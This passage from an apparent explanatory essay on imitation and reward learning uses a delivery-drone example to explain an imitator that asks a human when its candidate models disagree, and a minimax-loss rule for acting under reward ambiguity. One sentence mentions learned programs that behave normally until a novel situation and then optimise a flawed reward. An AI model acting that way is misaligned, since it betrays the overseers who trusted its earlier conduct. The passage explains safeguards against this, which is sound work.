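A learner can also wait until it reaches an unfamiliar situation and ask then. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that considers many models of the person it imitates. It updates their probabilities whenever the person acts, and takes seriously only the more probable ones. For each action $a$, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and it asks the person with whatever probability is left over:

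$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi} \pi(a \mid \text{history}).$$

On an ordinary morning, every serious model predicts that the walker will take the path, so the drone doesn't ask what to do. When a fence closes the path, the models disagree. One gives the road a probability of 0.9 and waiting 0.1, while another gives the road 0.2, the lawn 0.7 and waiting 0.1. The drone takes each action with the lowest probability that any serious model gives it, and asks the rest of the time. It therefore takes the road with probability 0.2, waits with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. It never crosses the lawn without asking, because the first model gives the lawn a probability of 0.

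This also handles the programs that undermined the KL penalty, which behave normally until a fence appears and then optimize a flawed reward. Here such a program can only make the drone ask more often, as long as the true model of the walker is among those the drone treats as plausible.

The questions become rarer over time. If $w$ is the true model's initial probability, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\alpha$ is the threshold for taking a model seriously, then

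$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \leq \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The drone may keep asking forever, but it must ask less and less often, because otherwise the sum would be infinite. The bound is far too loose to be a practical limit. With four actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, it would allow the drone to ask at every step for nearly ten trillion steps.

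A small simulation gave a more encouraging result. The imitator had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, clients wanted a recommendation roughly 12,300 times. The imitator asked for help about 487 times on average and handled the other 96 percent or so alone. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

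Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. Their proofs assume that one of the models matches the person exactly, which they concede is often unrealistic. Someone must also be available to answer at any moment. The answers, like DAgger's corrections, can teach the drone to take the road when a fence goes up, but not to use the roof.

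### Choosing while questions remain open

The drone may have to leave before anyone answers. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option $x$ whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

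Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set. When the goal is to choose a policy, $L(r,x)$ is how far $x$ falls short of the best policy if $r$ is the true reward.

The alternative is to average over the feasible set. In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for such averages. The averages depend only on the demonstrator's policy and the states it visits, so if each route is one action at the gate, the road, the roof and the lawn all get the same value. To tell these routes apart, the designers have to assign different probabilities to different objections.

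Suppose flying over the roof carries a penalty of either 0 or 20 minutes, and flying across the lawn carries a penalty of either 0 or 10,000 minutes. On a calm day, the drone chooses between the roof and the path. On a windy day with the path fenced off, it chooses between the lawn and the road.

| Rule | Roof or path | Lawn or road |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case reward | Path | Road |
| Smallest worst-case loss | Roof on 40% of days | Lawn on 1 day in 1,250 |
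| Best average, penalty has a 50% chance | Path | Road |
| Best average, penalty has a 1% chance | Roof | Road |
| Best average, penalty has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Roof | Lawn |

Minimizing the worst-case loss leads to a mixture of the path and the roof, because staying on the path can also be a mistake. The path wastes eight minutes if there is no objection to the roof, and the roof is 12 minutes worse than the path if there is one. Using the roof on 40 percent of days limits the average loss to 4.8 minutes in either case. This rule allows more novelty than maximizing the worst-case reward, which never uses the roof.

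But under the same arithmetic, the drone occasionally flies through the playground to hedge against wasting eight minutes on the road. The designers can prevent this by allowing only fixed choices, so the drone always takes the road. The drone then always takes the path on calm days too, so the designers would want to allow mixtures only where the worst outcome is tolerable.

Averaging gives the right answer for both routes when each penalty has a 1 percent chance. But that number can't be found in the walks along the path, and if the chance is overconfidently estimated at 1 in 10,000, the drone crosses the lawn every time.

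Lazzati and Metelli's rule also measures how much the missing evidence matters, because the smallest worst-case loss is what remains after the best possible hedging. For the roof, that loss is 4.8 minutes per trip, or eight hours over 100 trips, so it is worth asking somebody about the roof.
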